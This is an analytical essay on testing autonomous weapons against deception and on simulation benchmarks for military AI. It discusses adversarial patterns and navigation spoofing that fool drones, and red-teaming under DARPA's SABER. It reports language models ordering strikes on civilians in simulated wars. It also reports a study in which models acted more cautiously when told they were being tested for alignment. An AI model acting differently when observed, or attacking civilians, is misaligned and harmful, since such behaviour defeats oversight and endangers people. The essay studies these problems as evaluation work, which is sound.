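Researchers have also altered the appearance of objects so that recognition software misclassifies them, though a person may still recognize them. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019) reviewed early experiments and reported that such alterations could work in real environments, without inside knowledge of the software. Keeping a drone's program secret would therefore not be enough to protect it. According to the paper, checking a learned model against other models and different kinds of data should protect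 it better.

Wilson and Donnelly (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, went further and wrote that adversaries "now use" printed patterns to hide military equipment from drones or make it resemble something harmless. They cited other researchers for this claim and didn't describe a battlefield incident. DARPA's *SABER*, a page about a current research program, is more cautious. It says that researchers usually test these alterations under "relatively pristine control" and that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings.

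The published tests show that the weakness exists, but not how often an altered tank would fool a drone through dust, from a changing angle and at an unknown height. If the alteration only hides the tank, it is close to ordinary camouflage. The legal article *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* says that the basic intent behind such objects is "nothing new". An alteration that makes the drone identify a tank as an ambulance again raises the question of perfidy, especially if no human would have noticed the resemblance.

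### False positions and false maps

A drone may recognise everything in view and still miscalculate its position. Wilson and Donnelly describe how an enemy can jam the satellite signals that a drone uses to navigate or replace them with false ones. Jamming is easier to notice, so designers can program the drone to hold fire when it loses its position. A false signal can give the drone a wrong position that looks normal.

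The effect on the cemetery rule follows from simple geometry. Let t be the target's true position, c the cemetery's position on the map, and d the distance that counts as nearby. The drone calculates the target's position from its own, so an error e in its own position shifts the target by the same amount. It will consider the target near the cemetery only if:

|t + e − c| ≤ d

For soldiers in the middle of the cemetery, t = c. If d is 300 feet and the error is 400 feet, the drone places the soldiers outside the protected distance, so the prohibition evaluates to false. The same error affects the kill zone, so the drone might hold fire or attack people outside the zone.

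If the drone's camera also recognises the cemetery, the drone shifts both positions by e. The distance between them becomes |(t + e) − (c + e)| = |t − c|, so the error cancels out. A drone that can detect the landmark is therefore much safer than one that only has it on a map. Such a drone could also compare the cemetery's observed position with its mapped position and stop if they were 400 feet apart.

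False map data can have either effect. If an enemy adds a nonexistent hospital to the map, the governor may protect an arms depot. *Internet Attacks*, an early paper on rules of engagement for computer networks, called it perfidy to manipulate enemy systems into identifying military targets as neutral. Under the Cyber Law Toolkit's conditions, such manipulation is perfidy only if it also results in death, injury or perhaps capture, so a false hospital that merely protects a depot would not qualify.

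Deleting a real hospital from a robot's data endangers civilians more than adding a fake one, but it fits the definition of perfidy less well because it hides a real protected status instead of inventing a false one. Other rules still protect the hospital, but a side might delete it anyway if it wanted its opponent to commit an atrocity.

### What DARPA plans to test

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is DARPA's attempt to test military AI systems against an active opponent. It uses a red team, a group that plays the enemy to expose weaknesses. DARPA explained in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers had mostly carried out earlier attacks in laboratories, where they had complete control over the data and access to the AI's inner workings.

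In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the program, said that testers had focused too much on the AI model. An enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, or the links that carry data between them. This applies to the governor because a false assertion can start at any of these points.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes the plan, which begins with an autonomous ground vehicle and continues with a drone. Each exercise lasts nine months and contains four experiments. DARPA measures the red team by how much it degrades the system and by the time and money it needs to do so. DARPA wants the team's effectiveness to rise 20% above the starting level by the third experiment and 40% by the fourth. The red team is therefore supposed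 to improve, which no opponent in the governor's missions could do.

The results may still be of little use for judging compliance with the laws of war. The main measure is average speed for the ground vehicle and the success rate of reconnaissance or strike missions for the drone. A mission may count as failed whether the drone wastes a missile on a dummy or bombs an occupied house. To test a governor, DARPA would need to record unlawful attacks separately.

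The work is at an early stage. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists one SABER contract that runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced its own two-year contract, which includes field tests, but reported no findings. If the planned four months of preparation began in February 2026, the drone exercise would start around March 2027. DARPA says the operational risks "remain largely unknown".

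### Soldiers are deceived too

People also fire at dummy tanks, miss camouflaged ones and believe false reports. A machine that an enemy can sometimes deceive might still comply with the law better than the soldier it replaces. *Beyond the Ban*, a legal paper on autonomous weapons, judges them against human soldiers, which is fairer than demanding a machine that nobody can fool.

Human crews and drones can be fooled at the same average rate and still carry different risks. Suppose a new dummy has a 10% chance of fooling an observer. It will fool about ten of 100 human crews who judge independently. If it meets 100 drones with identical software under identical conditions, there is a 10% chance that it fools all of them and a 90% chance that it fools none. The average is again ten, but once the enemy has found a dummy that works, it will fool all 100 drones every time under the same conditions.

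Human crews share training and assumptions, so the same trick can fool many of them. Drones running the same program see an object from different heights and in different light, so a disguise that works on one may fail on another. Still, copies of one program have much more in common than people do. Wilson and Donnelly mention 33,000 AI kits of a single make for Ukrainian drones, so a trick that worked reliably on that software could have a very large effect. An army could limit the damage by using several independently developed systems.

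The force using the drone could also keep a person in the decision. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) discusses humans as "fail-safe" actors against attacks on AI. A person who looks at the picture may recognize an altered bus at once, but the trick will fool him too if he sees only the drone's label and a certainty of 0.95.

The comparison also depends on how fast crews and drones adapt. A crew that discovers a trick can warn others by radio within minutes, though some will miss the message or forget it. Engineers could do better, since one update could correct every drone, including those that have never encountered the trick. Updates work especially well for fixing a false map entry or a missing rule.

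Faulty recognition is harder to correct. The engineers need examples of the trick, and after retraining the software they have to check that it still recognises everything else. Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, warned that AI systems often contain "unpatchable bugs". If a trick exploits such a bug, the army may have to restrict where it uses the drone or add a different sensor.

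Suppose the enemy finds a new trick every 30 days and the engineers need ten days to correct each one. The drones are then vulnerable about a third of the time. If a correction takes 30 days or more, they are always vulnerable to at least one trick. The Marines needed one day to defeat a detector trained on six days of data, although nobody was trying to update it during that day.

These 10 or 30 days begin only when the engineers learn that something has gone wrong. A crew that bombs a dummy may notice that the wreck doesn't burn like a tank. But the governor's record would show a discriminated target, no broken prohibition and a valid obligation, as it would after a lawful attack on a real tank.

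## Can a more realistic simulation test perception and judgement together?

A simulator can expose mistakes that the governor's log would not show. If a robot has to work from simulated camera images, testers can compare what was in the scene with what the robot reported and what it then did. The 2009 missions did not allow this comparison.

Researchers have since designed more ambitious tests. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, which must find its targets in rendered images. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes a way to weigh military and ethical considerations automatically across many simulated situations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) puts language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in command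 of countries at war.

| Design | What the test supplies | What the system has to do | Does an enemy deceive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diller and colleagues | Approximate target locations and priorities | Recognise objects in images and decide which to mark as targets | No |
| Akay and colleagues | Trusted target recognition and reliable scores for each consideration | Combine the scores into a ranking | No |
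| Drinkall | The status of every target, in words | Choose a country's actions, turn by turn | Rival countries react and send messages, but the target descriptions are always true |

### A drone that finds its own targets

REBAR stands for Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness. A team from the University of Pennsylvania, Kitware (the company with a SABER contract) and four other organisations developed it with DARPA funding. A tester describes a scenario in ordinary English, and a language model converts it into settings for the simulator. A phrase such as "[1,2] vehicles [20-40] meters away" produces a set of scenes with different numbers of vehicles at different distances. Testers can also vary the weather, the quality of satellite navigation and the number of bystanders.

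In the demonstration, the quadrotor had to locate and report military assets such as a mobile radar. It received an approximate location and a priority for each asset, flew to the area and searched it in parallel strips. Before it could engage a target, it had to detect the object with enough confidence, observe it from several viewpoints and give it the same label in consecutive frames. Unlike the 2009 drone, it had to identify objects from images.

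The framework also lets testers replace the drone's vision software with a list of the objects in the images. The simulator can supply a perfect list, or the testers can deliberately make it worse. This lets them separate errors of perception from errors of reasoning.

Suppose the drone marks a target beside a bystander in 40 of 100 runs. The testers repeat the same runs but give the drone a perfect list of detections. If the number falls to five, poor vision caused most of the failures. If it stays near 40, the drone has correct information about the bystanders and marks the targets anyway. The number could also rise, because a drone with perfect vision finds more targets. The testers could then delete one bystander in ten from the list, then two in ten, and measure how quickly the drone's conduct gets worse.

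The cemetery mission lacked this experiment. Diller and colleagues built the means to run it, but they reported no results from a swap.

### How a failure can raise the score

REBAR divides good conduct into observables, which are items a computer can measure in each run. An observable might be "detects a particular vehicle". Observables feed into behaviours, behaviours into key attributes, and key attributes into five broad principles: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The demonstration used 135 observables, 121 behaviours and 43 key attributes.

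The principles come from 2019 recommendations by the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon. They overlap with the laws of war but also cover matters such as record-keeping, so a good overall score would not by itself show that a drone complied with Additional Protocol I.

Each observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the scene. If the robot passes, its score is that difficulty, adjusted by up to four points for how far it was from the pass mark. If it fails, the observable has no score. A behaviour or key attribute takes the lowest score among the items below it that have one. A separate figure, called confidence, is the share of observables that the robot passed.

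The paper's worked example has two runs and leaves out the small adjustment.

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable 1 (difficulty 30) | Pass: 30 | Fail: no score |
| Observable 2 (difficulty 80) | Pass: 80 | Pass: 80 |
| Observable 3 (difficulty 50) | Pass: 50 | Pass: 50 |
| Behaviour 1, from observables 1 and 2 | 30 | 80 |
| Behaviour 2, from observable 3 | 50 | 50 |
| Key attribute, from both behaviours | 30 | 50 |
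| Confidence in the key attribute | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |

The robot did worse in run 2, but its score rose from 30 to 50 because failing the easiest item removed the lowest number from the calculation. Its confidence fell from 100% to 67%. The final result averages the two runs, giving a score of 40 with a confidence of 83%.

A robot that passed everything in both runs would score 30 with 100% confidence, while one that failed observable 1 every time would score 50 with 67% confidence. If observable 1 were "does not mark targets near bystanders", a buyer who compared only the scores would choose the more dangerous robot. Diller and colleagues separated the two figures so that users could track successes and failures independently, which is reasonable as long as nobody quotes the score without the confidence.

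Another problem is that the paper's general formula would hide the failure in run 2. It calculates confidence from the items directly below a node, and both behaviours still have a score in that run, so it would give 2/2, or 100%. The worked example avoids this by counting the three observables at the bottom, so it is the better guide for anyone rebuilding the system.

Confidence also gives all observables equal weight. If each of the 135 counted once, a robot that failed only the one about bystanders would have an overall confidence above 99%. The useful results are those for individual key attributes.

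The difficulty figure also needs careful interpretation. In the paper's example for vehicle detection, REBAR bases it on whichever of four conditions is easiest (time of day, rain, fog or altitude). A clear midday view from 500 metres has a difficulty of 10, and so does a rain-free view from 6,000 metres in the thickest fog, eight hours from noon. This rule keeps a robot from being credited with handling a harder scene than it has earned, but a scene in which a robot fails at "low difficulty" may not have been easy. The so-called ethical difficulty in this example also depends entirely on visibility, so a wounded man lying in bright sunshine would count as an easy case.

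### Good recognition, poor restraint

Diller and colleagues ran the quadrotor in 215 configurations spanning 12 levels of difficulty. It classified civilians, enemies and other objects well and usually accomplished its mission, but it did badly at holding back from marking targets near bystanders. Confidence that it would hold back was low even at low difficulty levels, and they concluded that nobody should deploy the drone where civilians were likely to be present.

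This result supports testing perception and judgement separately. The drone would have passed both a test of recognition alone and a test of mission success.

It is less clear why the drone failed. The pattern suggests poor judgement, since the drone could generally tell civilians from enemies. But it may not have noticed the bystander in every run where it marked a target. In the paper's example, a robot passes vehicle detection if it finds the vehicle in half of the frames where the vehicle is visible, with a certainty above 0.35. A robot could pass a similar test for bystanders and still miss one when it marks a target.

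The drone may also simply have had no rule against marking a target near a bystander. The conditions that the paper lists for engaging a target cover certainty, viewpoints and consistent labels, but not bystanders. If there was no such rule, the test exposed a gap in the specification, which a governor could fill by adding that one prohibition. The drone would then comply whenever it detected the bystander, and its remaining failures would come from its vision. Running the same configurations again with the prohibition and both kinds of detection would properly test a governor that depends on a camera.

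The results also don't show how often the drone mistook a civilian for an enemy. The paper lists four settings for the runs: the direction of approach, the degree of concealment, and the density and proximity of civilians. Rain and fog are not among them, although the framework can vary both and the paper shows example detections in different weather. The listed values allow only 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations, so the 215 configurations must have differed in some way that the paper doesn't list.

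No enemy in these runs tried to deceive the drone. Concealment can make an object harder to see, but nobody put out dummies, faked a surrender or learned from earlier flights. Diller and colleagues acknowledged that simulation cannot measure a drone's physical resistance to an adversary's manipulation, or whether its off switch will work. They also found it laborious to break principles down into observables, a job that requires experts in both robotics and the mission. (Whether rendered streets resemble real ones closely enough is a matter for validation against field data.)

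DARPA also has a program called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which aims to measure how well autonomous weapons can follow ethical norms. The REBAR paper acknowledges DARPA funding but doesn't name a program, so the acknowledgement doesn't show that its findings are ASIMOV results. The "asimov-benchmark" in its references is a separate project on robot safety.

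### Letting the data set the weights

REBAR measures whether a robot passes each item. Akay and colleagues, at the University of New South Wales, instead studied how to combine several ethical measurements into one figure when a computer runs far more simulations than a commander could review. In their scheme, people design the measurements, the computer sets how much each one counts, and people then choose among the best options.

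Their main method relies on variance, a measure of how widely a set of numbers is spread. The simulator puts a weapon through many situations in each of two or more scenarios and scores it on each consideration, such as proportionality. The computer then takes these steps:

1. It calculates the variance of each consideration's scores within each scenario.
2. It turns those variances into shares that add up to 1. If they are 1 and 4, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8.
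3. It calculates the entropy of the shares, E = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each share. With two scenarios, entropy is 1 if the shares are equal and 0 if one scenario has all the variance.
4. It divides each consideration's entropy by the total to get its weight.

In the example, an autonomous weapon faces an approaching column of enemy armour. The two considerations are force protection (an approximation of the military advantage) and proportionality. Scenario 1 has average scores of 15 for force protection and 4 for proportionality, and scenario 2 has 8 and 10. The computer multiplies each average by its weight and adds the results. The scenario with the higher total is supposed to be the better one for using the weapon.

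Akay and colleagues tried three ways of setting the weights.

| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the variances | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Distance from an expert's prior estimate | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Difference between the entropies | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

The expert's estimate reverses the ranking. Akay and colleagues reasonably took this as evidence that human judgement is important, but flaws in the other two methods make the comparison hard to interpret.

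The entropy method does the opposite of what they intended. They argued that a consideration should count for less if its variance is similar in every scenario, because it then does little to distinguish them. But entropy is highest when the variances are similar, so force protection, which has the more even split (0.74 to 0.26), gets the larger weight. Using one minus the entropy would match their aim and give weights of about 0.38 for force protection and 0.62 for the other consideration. Scenario 2 would then score higher, by 9.25 to 8.15.

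When there are only two considerations, the third method always weights them equally, because its formula gives both the same value, E₁ + E₂ − 1. The table would therefore show an even split whatever the data were.

Even with the right formula, variance is a strange way to measure ethical importance. Akay and colleagues wrote that if casualties are high in every scenario, they should carry less weight. In law, uniformly high civilian casualties may be a reason to reject every option, even though a constant can't help choose between them. A weighted sum also lets a large military advantage make up for a poor proportionality score, as it does when scenario 1 ranks first. Arkin's governor is closer to the law in this respect, because no amount of military advantage can override its prohibitions.

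The example tests perception even less than the 2009 missions did. The weapon has "trusted" recognition and tracking, and the system provides "reliable scores" for both considerations. The paper gives accuracy figures for the sensors, including a target precision of 85% (15 of every 100 objects flagged as targets are something else), but the calculation uses none of them. The group also drew 1,200 numbers from a distribution to stand in for the simulator's output, so no simulated vehicle moved.

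### Language models at war

Drinkall's simulations test judgement in a much more open way. A crisis among six invented countries begins when one of them, Oceana, launches a surprise attack on its neighbour Eastland. The same language model decides for all six. On each of 14 turns, every country can send messages and choose up to three other actions from a list of 30, ranging from peace talks to air strikes. Another part of the program, also a language model, summarises the turn and starts the next one.

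Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with ten runs per model set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The main measure was the number of strikes on purely civilian targets, which would violate the principle of distinction. Drinkall also counted strikes on "dual-use" targets, such as railway stations and power plants, which may be lawful depending on the circumstances.

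| Model | Civilian strikes per run | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

Six countries could each take up to three actions other than messages on each of 14 turns, for a maximum of 252 per run, so civilian strikes were a small fraction even for Llama. But in each strike, a model had ordered an attack on something like a hospital or a refugee camp. These orders became more common as the crisis went on. An average of 2.5% of runs included a civilian strike on each of the first four turns, compared with 25.3% on each of the last five.

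Drinkall also estimated the harm each strike might cause, using the average death toll of three of the deadliest recorded attacks on similar targets. By this measure, the average rose from 16.5 deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These figures are useful only for comparing runs. They come from extreme cases, and the paper is inconsistent about some of them. It gives a refugee camp a value of 86 in the main text and 64 in the appendix.

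The models did not have to identify targets, because the list of actions described the refugee camp option as a strike on a displaced-persons settlement, "causing extensive civilian harm". A model that chose it had therefore not mistaken the camp for a military target. Drinkall refers to the fog of war in the title but acknowledges that the simulation leaves out uncertain information and random events.

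This makes the results stronger evidence about judgement, because bad vision can't explain them. It also means that a very simple governor could have prevented every civilian strike by blocking the five actions labelled as civilian, although nobody attaches those labels in advance on a real battlefield.

The design may have encouraged violence because, as Drinkall pointed out, half of the 30 actions were strikes. There was also no human baseline to show how officers would have played the same crisis. The models are now old, so their results are a poor guide to what current ones would do.

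### Newer models and unreliable reports

A more recent test, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), gave 21 language models 519 multiple-choice questions on the laws of war, rules of engagement and U.S. military ethics regulations. The best model scored 95.4% and the worst 81.1%. One question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians and offer a "significant" military advantage, then asks which rule applies. The correct answer is the proportionality rule, which a model can choose without estimating the deaths itself or deciding whether they are excessive.

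GPT-4o was one of the two models that scored 95.4% on the multiple-choice test, yet it ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about a third of Drinkall's runs. The two tests differ in many ways, and some of the multiple-choice questions are about topics such as officers' financial disclosures. Still, a model can evidently choose the right rule in an exam and fail to follow it during a long simulated crisis.

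Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing legal judgement in realistic detail in *WARBENCH*. They wrote 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, removed the real names and asked nine models to draft a plan of action. Some scenarios involved human shields, cultural sites or military targets next to protected buildings. The models' plans complied with between 31.0% (Llama 3.2 3B, a small model) and 92.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the legal constraints. Of the violations, 38% involved disproportionate force and 27% involved attacks on protected sites.

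Models that mentioned more of the relevant legal constraints also complied more often. Li and colleagues concluded that most violations happened because a model failed to notice that a rule applied. The small models, for example, often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Noticing that a rule applies is a kind of recognition, though here it starts from a written description.

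Small models matter here because a drone can't carry the hardware that large ones need. Li and colleagues ran three small models on a laptop and compressed them further to save memory. With the strongest compression, Llama 3.2 3B's compliance fell from 31.0% to 7.5%. It still took about 17 seconds to reach a decision, well over the five seconds the researchers allowed for urgent tactical choices.

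Three language models assigned the scores, using checklists written by experts in military law. All three were also among the nine models being tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, they agreed with human experts between 85% and 93% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a score of 31% from one of 92%, but not to establish that Claude Opus 4.6 is better than GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 88.5%.

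Li and colleagues also tested what happens when information is missing or false, by deleting part of each scenario or replacing facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the problem of a deceived governor. Claude Opus 4.6's score for decision quality fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40% of the information was missing, and to 0.48 when 40% was contradictory.

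When details about terrain and nearby civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, models often based their plans on the troop numbers alone, without becoming more cautious or requesting the missing facts. The governor would make the same mistake with an unmapped cemetery if it took the lack of a record to mean that no cemetery was there.

However, decision quality covers the choice of targets, the allocation of forces, timing and the safety of one's own troops, but not legality. A plan could lose points for sending too few soldiers but none for endangering a village. Li and colleagues measured legal compliance separately, but they did not report how it changed when the information got worse. Scoring the same plans against the legal checklists would show whether false reports lead to unlawful attacks or merely to ineffective ones.

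Other simulations with recent models measure different behaviour. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) measured how far GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini escalated in simulated nuclear crises. A model's readiness to threaten nuclear war is important, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell a soldier from a farmer.

### When a model can tell it is in a test

Earlier research cited in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that language models can sometimes recognise from a prompt that they are being tested. Their behaviour in a simulation is therefore weaker evidence of what they would do in real use. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 scenarios. Adding one sentence that told the models they were being tested for alignment with human values reduced the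 average rating from 20.72 to 7.29, and all 20 models became less willing.

The effect could make a dangerous model look safe in a simulation. Its implications for models that behaved badly in one are less clear. A model that treats Oceana and Eastland as pieces in a game might order a strike that it would refuse if it believed the people were real, or it might behave even worse outside the test.

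## What would it take to carry a simulated result over to the field?

If engineers gave the governor a camera, added the missing rules and ran it in a simulator until it stopped making unlawful attacks, they would know how the drone behaves among simulated people. They would also need measurements from outside the simulator to predict how it would behave among real people.

### Comparing a simulator with the field

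Engineers validate a simulator for a stated use, such as predicting how often a drone recognises a surrendering soldier from 500 metres, by comparing its predictions with field measurements. Before measuring, they write down the simulator's predictions and decide how large an error they can accept.

In a hypothetical case, a simulator predicts that a drone will recognise raised hands in 90 of 100 passes in clear air and in 80 of 100 in smoke. Engineers then fly the drone over volunteers on a test range, and it succeeds 88 times in clear air and 45 times in smoke, again out of 100 passes each. Chance could easily explain the difference of two in clear air, but not the difference of 35 in smoke. The engineers can therefore use the simulator to predict how often the drone will recognise raised hands in clear air, but not in smoke.

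They could thicken the simulated smoke until the prediction falls to 45, but the match would prove little because they would have adjusted the model to produce it. They would need to test the correction on new flights, preferably in a different kind of smoke.

A simulator that is accurate enough for one use may not be for another. Predicting correctly how a drone turns in the wind doesn't show that the simulated farmers look like real ones. Errors can also cancel out. If the simulated camera is too sharp and the simulated streets are too crowded, the predicted number of mistakes may be right in one town and badly wrong in the next. So engineers should check the individual parts of the simulation against the real world, as well as the final score.

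Civilian behaviour is probably the hardest part to validate, because engineers can measure how a bomb falls but can't stage an air raid to see which way families run. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, called for test scenarios and measures that include factors relevant to the laws of war, and for better models of the civilian environment. Records of past mistakes could supply some of the scenarios, including ones a scenario writer might not think of. For example, CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, described a case in Afghanistan where soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons.

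### What a simulation can leave out

No simulator includes everything, and some omissions have no bearing on legal compliance. For example, a simulator can leave out engine failures over empty desert, because a drone crashing there doesn't violate the laws of war. An omission bears on legality if it could change whom an attack harms, what the attacker could have known, or whether the attacker could still have stopped it.

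| What the simulation leaves out | What could happen in the field | Why it matters legally |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor faults | A camera freezes and keeps sending a picture of an empty road | The attacker fails to verify the target or notice civilians |
| Lost links | An operator sees a school bus arrive but can't reach the drone | Nobody can cancel an attack that has become unlawful |
| Smoke | A white flag or a red cross disappears from view | The drone attacks protected people |
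| Moving civilians | A taxi drives towards the convoy after the bomb's release | The estimate of civilian harm is out of date |
| Weapon error | The bomb lands away from the chosen point | The damage reaches people or buildings that the search had excluded |
| Operator haste | Two tired officers approve an override without reading the warnings | People skip precautions that were feasible |

Two of these omissions would have mattered in the convoy mission. If the bomb took 30 seconds to fall, a taxi travelling at 30 miles an hour could cover 1,320 feet in that time, enough to take it from outside the 2,000-foot radius for civilian casualties to well inside it. And if the bomb landed 200 feet off course, its 500-foot radius for structural damage could include a hospital 600 feet from the planned point of impact.

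The effect of an omission also depends on the rest of the design. If a drone flies home when it loses its link, the mission fails, but if it carries on and attacks, the operator can't use the governor's emergency stop because the command never arrives.

### How many clean trials?

Even with a perfect simulator, a tester would have to decide how many successful runs are enough. Let p be the chance that the system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

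p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials, all without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The bound of 78% after two clean trials means that a system failing that often would still pass both about once in 20 attempts. It is not an estimate of how often the system fails. To rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 in total if one fails.

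Whether a rate of 1 in 10,000 is strict depends on what counts as a trial. If each civilian observed is a trial, a drone that observes 1,000 civilians a day will misidentify one every ten days on average.

At ten flights a day, field testers would need more than eight years to complete 30,000 flights. A simulator could do the same number of runs far sooner, but those runs put an upper bound only on the failure rate in the simulator. If the engineers also have 300 field flights without a failure, the upper bound on the field failure rate is about 1%, and a million more simulated runs won't lower it unless the engineers assume that the simulator is accurate. The simulated runs are still useful for finding failures cheaply and for choosing which scenes to try on the range.

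The formula also requires testers to draw their trials at random from field conditions. Suppose a drone never fails in clear air but fails in 5% of scenes with smoke. Testers run 30,000 trials in clear air, all successful, and calculate a bound of 0.01% on the failure rate. If a tenth of the scenes in the field contain smoke, the true failure rate is 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, 50 times the bound.

Repeating the same scenes causes a similar problem. Testers could write 100 scenes and run each one 300 times, for 30,000 runs in total. If the result depends only on the scene, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3%, the same as for 100 trials.

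Arkin's group wrote the cemetery and convoy missions to demonstrate particular rules rather than sampling drone missions at random, so even the 78% bound doesn't strictly apply to them.

Testers can run a rare and dangerous scene much more often than it occurs in the field, then weight its results by how often it occurs there. This requires a good estimate of that frequency, which may go out of date when the front line moves or the enemy adapts to the drone.

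### From a simulated dogfight to a real one

DARPA's work on air combat is a well-documented case of software moving from a simulator to a real aircraft. In August 2020 the agency held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s against each other. The winner, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot five fights to none.

The simulator gave the program exact data on its opponent's position and movement, an advantage no pilot has in the air. The program also won many exchanges by flying straight at the other aircraft and shooting. Air Force training rules forbid this because the two planes may collide, but a collision in the simulator would have killed nobody.

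In December 2022 DARPA and the Air Force began flying such programs in the X-62A, a modified F-16 whose software can take over the controls. Several organisations supplied the programs, so the flights did not simply retest the 2020 winner. After the first flights, Ryan Hefron, who managed the work at DARPA, reported no major problems but said there were some differences from the simulated results, as he had expected.

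The X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 for the first time in September 2023. According to DARPA's announcement the following April, the teams had by then made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The teams had to make the programs obey the safety rules that human pilots follow in training, including limits on how close the planes could get to each other. The fights began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to attacks and head-on passes. Safety pilots were on board to take control if needed, but DARPA said they did not have to intervene in the dogfights.

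This is good evidence that skills learned in simulation can transfer to a real aircraft with enough further work, but weaker evidence about reliability. Even if all 21 flights had been independent trials of one fixed program and none had failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would have been about 13%. The teams kept changing the software, so the flights don't establish even that bound.

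The flights also involved few of the problems that arise with the governor. There was only one opponent, everyone knew who was flying it, and neither side fired live weapons. A program can dogfight very well without ever having to decide whether someone on the ground is surrendering.

### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe any tests, set an acceptable failure rate or require the state to publish its findings.

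Because of the words "some or all", test results broken down by condition are more useful to the lawyers reviewing a weapon than one overall score. If a drone reliably recognises tanks in open country but confuses farmers with fighters near villages, the lawyers could approve it for the first setting and prohibit it in the second. They couldn't do this if the report said only that the drone had passed 98% of its simulated missions.

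Joining the Protocol doesn't guarantee a good review. At the 2026 United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the Protocol had effective review procedures, while some members had none.

Software updates complicate the review because the weapon the lawyers approved may behave differently a month later. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts that conducts those talks, recommends a new review when a change significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets or what effects it is expected to have. At the group's session in August and September 2026, New Zealand objected to a similar threshold because a state might have to carry out a review to find out whether a change had a substantial effect. The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep the threshold so that minor changes would not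 automatically trigger a review.

New Zealand's objection is strong for software that learns from examples, since retraining it on tanks may change how it classifies tractors. But a full legal review of every small correction would delay urgent fixes, including those that protect civilians. A reasonable compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of recorded scenes after every update and have lawyers review the update if the results for any protected group got worse.

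### The American directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on the design, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It calls for rigorous verification and validation and realistic tests. The weapons must work as expected in realistic operational environments, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. This standard is much more demanding than the 2009 missions could meet, but the directive doesn't specify how many trials are enough.

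Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or officials had granted waivers, so the statement is not evidence that the process works.

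The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a new one within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The revision, due by 3 September, was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared. As far as public sources show, the 2023 text was still in force in November.

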